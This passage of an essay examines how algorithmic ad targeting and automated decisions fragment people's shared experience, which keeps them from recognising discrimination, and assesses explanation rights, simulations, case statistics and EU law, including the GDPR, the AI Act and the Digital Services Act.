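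The formula could assign a deficit of zero to Carmita Wood, Fricker's main example of hermeneutical injustice. In 1974 the shared stock of concepts did not include sexual harassment, so Wood could have had access to everything in it. The formula can record unequal access to existing concepts but not a failure to form new ones. A separate formula for unequal participation could register women's marginalisation. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi also call their approach a deliberate simplification that does not capture the whole wrong.

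*Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the same group, applies this thinking to advertising. It distinguishes hermeneutical deprivation, in which people don't receive content they need to interpret an experience, from hermeneutical distortion, in which repeated narrow or sensational messages mislead them. If campaigns about Alzheimer's disease reach only older people, a younger person with early symptoms may not recognise them. Adverts about ADHD that repeat broad checklists of symptoms may lead people to misclassify themselves.

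To see how a platform might take such harms into account, Quaresmini and colleagues simulated one that decides whether to show a single advert to each user. The platform weighs the money it expects from a click against the value of showing something else. It also counts a hermeneutical cost for each user:

cost = [−θρ + ω(1 − ρ)]d + ξ(1 − d)

The variable d is 1 if the platform shows the advert and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ is the probability that the user understands it. Understanding earns a reward θ, misunderstanding incurs a penalty ω, and withholding the advert incurs a penalty ξ. The platform multiplies these penalties by a weight, set to 0.01 in every run, and subtracts the result from its economic gain.

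In the main simulations, users in group A had an average probability of 0.4 of understanding the advert, and users in group B had 0.7. Quaresmini and colleagues varied one of four things at a time: the value of showing group B something else, group B's reward for understanding, its penalty for misunderstanding, and the penalty for withholding the advert. They ran each setting 100 times and compared an unconstrained platform with platforms that followed one of three fairness rules:

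| Rule | What must be equal across the two groups |
| --- | --- |
| Parity of exposure | The share of users who see the advert |
| Equality of opportunity | The share who see it, with each user weighted by their probability of clicking |
| Equality of hermeneutical opportunity | The share who see it, with each user weighted by their probability of understanding |

The unconstrained platform showed the advert less often to the group that was less profitable to reach. The gap exceeded ten percentage points when the value of showing group B something else was high. Each rule brought the gap close to zero and reduced the platform's utility by at most about 2%, with equality of opportunity reducing it the most.

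Differences in understanding explained little of this gap. In the standard setting, a click was worth 0.2, and showing something else was worth 0.03 for a user in group A and 0.05 for a user in group B. A platform maximising only revenue would therefore show the advert to users whose click probability was at least 0.15 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Including the hermeneutical costs, Quaresmini and colleagues' formula lowers these thresholds only to about 0.14 and 0.24 for users with average understanding. The group that lost out also understood the advert better. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the parameters in advance rather than estimating them from data.

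They cite Milano and Prunkl for the point that personalisation isolates people in similar situations, but their model leaves that isolation out. It adds up a separate cost for each user, so what one person understands never depends on what another has seen. Suppose the platform showed every vacancy to equal shares of men and women, and everyone understood every advert. This would end the discrimination, which matters a great deal, but users would have no way of knowing it had ended, and they would not notice if the platform dropped the rule a month later.

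A platform can deliver a concept only after somebody has formed it. No advertiser in 1973 could have sent Carmita Wood a leaflet on sexual harassment, however fairly leaflets were distributed. She lacked contact with other women who had been through the same thing, and such contact is a relation between people rather than a good that each of them can receive separately.

The simulation by Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi comes somewhat closer, because its 100 simulated people influence one another. They are split into two equal groups, with more links within groups than between them. Over 50 time steps, the platform either leaves people's influence alone or boosts the influence of one group or of a random half of the population. Boosting a random half made attention more unequal overall, while boosting one group produced a larger difference in attention between the two groups. But these simulated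 people pass on opinions, whereas Farley's students compared what had happened to them. A model of Milano and Prunkl's argument would have to include how much of one another's experience people can see and how much they need to see to notice a pattern.

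## What the argument implies for rights to an explanation

Milano and Prunkl discuss explanations only in passing and do not defend a legal right to one. But their argument bears on any such right, because an explanation normally tells one person about one decision, whereas they hold that people often need to compare decisions to recognise a wrong.

### The rejected applicant

Milano and Prunkl come closest to discussing rights to an explanation in the case of a job applicant who doesn't get an interview. She knows that marking women down is discrimination, but not that it has happened to her, and she may assume her CV lacked something. If the employer offers a plausible reason, such as a missing qualification, she may accept it and stop asking. A statistical analysis would show that the policy treats her demographic group unfairly and that the reason was misleading. Milano and Prunkl say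 this can happen when the trait in the explanation is a proxy for a protected characteristic but did not cause the rejection. They call it a form of gaslighting. They see the same thing in medicine, where a patient finds an algorithm's decision harder to challenge because a trusted doctor presents it.

"Gaslighting" usually implies an intention to make someone doubt her own judgement, but an employer may sincerely believe the explanation it gives. The word therefore describes the effect on the applicant better than it describes the employer's conduct. Even if the employer had given the true reason, the applicant might have understood the decision no better.

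Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a program rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year. Ten of the men and 40 of the women have such a gap. All 50 receive the same true explanation, that they would have got an interview without the gap. The program does not use sex, so a man with the same CV as a rejected woman would have been rejected too. Only the pass rates, 90% for men and 60% for women, show that the rule disadvantages women much more than men.

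The rejected applicants could not work this out even if they all met. They would notice that 40 of the 50 people in the room were women. But they would see the same split if 400 women and 100 men had applied and the rule had rejected a tenth of each. To tell the two situations apart, they would need to know how many men and how many women passed. Milano and Prunkl make the general point that identifying discrimination takes "population-level information". Unlike Farley's students at Cornell, these applicants would need more than conversation.

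Pass rates alone would show that something in the process disadvantaged women, but not what it was. The explanations are still useful because they identify the career gap. Together, the pass rates and explanations give a rejected woman a claim she can make, though they would not prove that the rule was unlawful, since the employer might be able to justify it.

Adverts are a harder case because people get no explanation for the ones they are not shown. Industry schemes such as YourAdChoices tell people why they are seeing a particular advert. A woman might be told, perhaps correctly, that she sees a vacancy for a cleaner because she lives nearby, but hear nothing about the engineering vacancy shown to her neighbour. Milano and colleagues argued in 2021 that even adequate explanations of this kind would not alert people to such omissions or give them a sufficient basis for a remedy. They also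 thought it unfair to make consumers responsible for protecting themselves from targeting they cannot see.

### What one person can contest

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh published an influential defence of the right to explanation in 2022. According to Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), she bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which centrally involves being able to contest decisions. The career-gap example is compatible with that interest, because an applicant who learns why she failed can explain the gap in her next application. But she can hardly object to discrimination that the explanation she received gives her no reason to suspect.

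Huang and Grote ask how much people can contest with a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in a person's data would have changed the decision. A lender might say that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and they are the standard way of giving recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote define contestability, by contrast, as having enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked, or at least reviewed.

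Milano and Prunkl discuss the case of Kyle Behm, which they take from Vredenburgh. Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after employers used personality tests to screen applicants, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to establish that his disorder had lowered the score and that it was irrelevant to the work. Huang and Grote suspect that he may not have realised at first that his disorder was relevant to the test. Milano and Prunkl would call that a failure of application, and a counterfactual about test scores would not correct it by itself.

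Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Behm might also have got an interview if he had had more work experience, and an employer that wants to avoid a dispute can tell him only that. Giving him every relevant counterfactual would soon become impractical, because each combination of traits needs its own check. For example, a program might reject a Black woman who would have passed if she were a white man, but not if she were a white woman or a Black man. Two traits require three checks, and ten require 1,023.

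Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions with help from a case worker, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. The applicant with the career gap could then ask whether the result would have been different if she were a man, and learn that it would not. She could also ask about the gap and learn that it was decisive. Both answers would be correct, but she would not learn the pass rates from either. Huang and Grote limit their argument to individual claims and point out that a model can harm a group unjustly without harming every member of it.

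The case worker might help her more than the questions would. Huang and Grote value case workers partly because they know about previous cases. A case worker who had advised 20 women with career gaps would be in a position similar to Farley's when Carmita Wood came to her office, and could start looking for a pattern.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* takes a dimmer view of standard explanations. In it, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove that common explanation methods, even combined with sound intuitions about how a model should behave, can show only that it makes errors somewhere near a person's case. That is too weak to overturn the decision itself. They propose three better kinds of evidence:

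- **Incorrect data.** The person shows that the organisation had wrong information about them, and that the correct information would have changed the result.
- **Conflicting models.** Developers could usually have trained many other models that fit the evidence equally well. If 60 of 100 such models reject an applicant and 40 accept her, Freiesleben and colleagues estimate at least a 40% chance that a model picked from among them gets her case wrong by the lender's own standard.
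- **Overruling evidence.** The person supplies a relevant fact that the model did not consider, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts.

Each of these can help someone whose problem lies in their own case. If a bank has recorded a woman's debts wrongly, she needs to see her file, but she doesn't need to know how other customers fared. The applicant with the career gap might win an interview by showing that she had kept up her skills. But the rule would still apply to the other 39 women, who would not hear of her success unless she told them.

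### Evidence from 168 legal cases

In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, argues that people need access to evidence as well as an explanation. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged a decision involving an algorithm. Of these, 120 had reached an outcome. The challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

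The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among cases with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% both where the organisation had given a detailed explanation and where it had given none. All four cases in which people had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

These figures do not show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and people who find nothing incriminating in the evidence may drop their claims. A strong case may also be more likely both to persuade a judge to order disclosure and to win. Stewart coded every case alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, the answer on access was the same 94% of the time, which shows consistency but not accuracy. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim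 about the system, so well-prepared cases were more likely to be counted as having access. The tables also differ slightly, with 11 resolved cases without access in one and 13 in another.

Two of the cases are more relevant to Milano and Prunkl's argument than the totals are. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a government agency, obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup because it could compare results across applicants and show that the company's software filtered out older people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), by contrast, an individual defendant could neither verify his score from the COMPAS reoffending tool nor compare his treatment with that of similar defendants, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the tool's use.

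Stewart proposes a right to test a system before going to court, with up to 50 queries. In an invented example, a 58-year-old called Maria changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. She will easily guess that her age counted against her, because everyone knows that graduation years reveal age. A woman whose score rose when she removed a career gap might also guess why. But a borrower who found that her score depended on browsing late at night on an old phone would have no idea whom else the rule affected or what they had in common. Stewart also suggests letting people who test a system share the patterns they find, and this part of the proposal comes closest to what Milano and Prunkl think is missing.

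Stewart points out that an applicant cannot contest her own rejection merely by citing an audit that found a 3% disparity between groups. She also needs something that connects the disparity to her case, which an individual explanation can provide.

### European Union law in December 2026

The EU's explanation rights give people information about their own cases. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, people can obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes significant decisions about them solely by automated means, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions. Where it allows them, people generally have the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

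The EU Court of Justice clarified Article 15 on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation might meet this duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the limits that Huang and Grote describe apply to it.

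Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to query a model with other inputs and to learn how much their results vary between equally good models. Even on this generous reading, people would learn nothing about the model's results for anyone else. In 2021, Milano and colleagues made the broader complaint that the GDPR focuses on individual rights and largely ignores collective harms.

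Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit. If a decision based on such a system significantly and adversely affects someone, they can ask the organisation to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help.

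The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules that classify and govern these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it did not change or postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it may have little effect until the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market by then may be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

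The omnibus on AI was one of two proposals that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025. The other concerns data, including personal data, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

Group-level information mostly goes to authorities and companies. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. An equality body such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could use this power to look for a pattern like the one in the career-gap example. A new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For most systems it creates no duty to look for bias, and it does not require companies to tell applicants what they find.

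### Restoring the comparison

Milano and Prunkl suggest several solutions but leave a full treatment to others. Platforms could build searchable repositories of the content they show to different audiences, give researchers data on targeting, and redesign their services so that users can compare what they see. Regulators could limit targeting to lower-risk settings or ban some of it. Milano and Prunkl also warn that regulation will make gaps in shared concepts worse if the affected groups have no part in it.

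This last point goes back to the 2021 paper, in which Milano and colleagues contrast two ways of governing adverts. In the "monitoring model", a regulator or platform can see what each person sees, but people cannot see one another's adverts. In the "civic model", they can see parts of one another's personal contexts and can also see what the monitor is doing. The paper proposes four pathways to the civic model:

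| Pathway | How it would work | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy targeting | Advertisers use only broad categories, or adverts also reach some people outside the target group | Does more for privacy than for comparison |
| Targeting quotas | Only a set share of adverts, or of showings of one advert, may be targeted | People still cannot see the targeted share |
| A ban on targeting | Adverts depend on the page, not the person | Fails if the page itself is personalised |
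| A rebuilt public forum | Volunteers share what they see, or companies publish outcomes by group | Needs cooperation from platforms |

Noise and quotas would work best against harmful adverts. If the sexist car advert reached a few people who disliked the stereotype, one of them might complain. Noise and quotas would do less about omissions, since a woman who happened to see an engineering vacancy would not learn that most women had not seen it.

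The rebuilt forum deals with omissions more directly. Milano and colleagues cite the Citizen Browser project, in which the news organisation The Markup planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. They also suggest that companies should regularly publish a statistic called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the career-gap example, women make up 80% of those rejected and 40% of those accepted. But if the employer compares only people with the same career history, the disparity disappears, because everyone with a gap fails and everyone without one passes. The choice of relevant respects therefore partly determines whether the figures show a problem, which is a good reason to give the affected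 groups a say in it.

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act put part of this programme into law. Article 39 requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable repository of adverts that shows each advert's content, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain platform data to study systemic risks.

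The repository helps when an advertiser deliberately excludes women, because the targeting criteria would reveal it. It helps less with the Facebook job adverts, because Global Witness did not target either sex, and for such adverts the Act does not require separate figures for the men and women reached. Researchers with access under Article 40 could look for the skew, but users would depend on them to do so and to publish what they found. Neither article covers an employer, a bank or a hospital that profiles people outside a very large platform, so neither would have exposed the health-care algorithm.

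The most serious drawback of going further is the loss of privacy. Adverts can reveal a great deal about the person who receives them, as the rehabilitation adverts in the Google experiment show. Letting neighbours see one another's feeds would end fragmentation, but the intrusion would be unacceptable. Milano and colleagues acknowledge that even a dataset of adverts sorted by audience raises privacy concerns, and they report that Facebook moved to shut down the Citizen Browser project on privacy grounds. Individual explanations carry a similar risk, because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote accept a cap on queries for this reason, although a cap makes useful evidence harder to find.

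Group totals reveal much less. The career-gap example needs only four numbers, none of which identifies anybody. But if only three women had applied, publishing that none had passed would reveal to everyone who knew them that they had failed. An employer would also have to record applicants' ethnicity to publish pass rates by ethnicity, and some applicants would rather not disclose it. Article 4a of the AI Act protects such data by forbidding companies that use it for bias checks from giving others access to it, which also prevents outside groups from repeating the checks on the original data.
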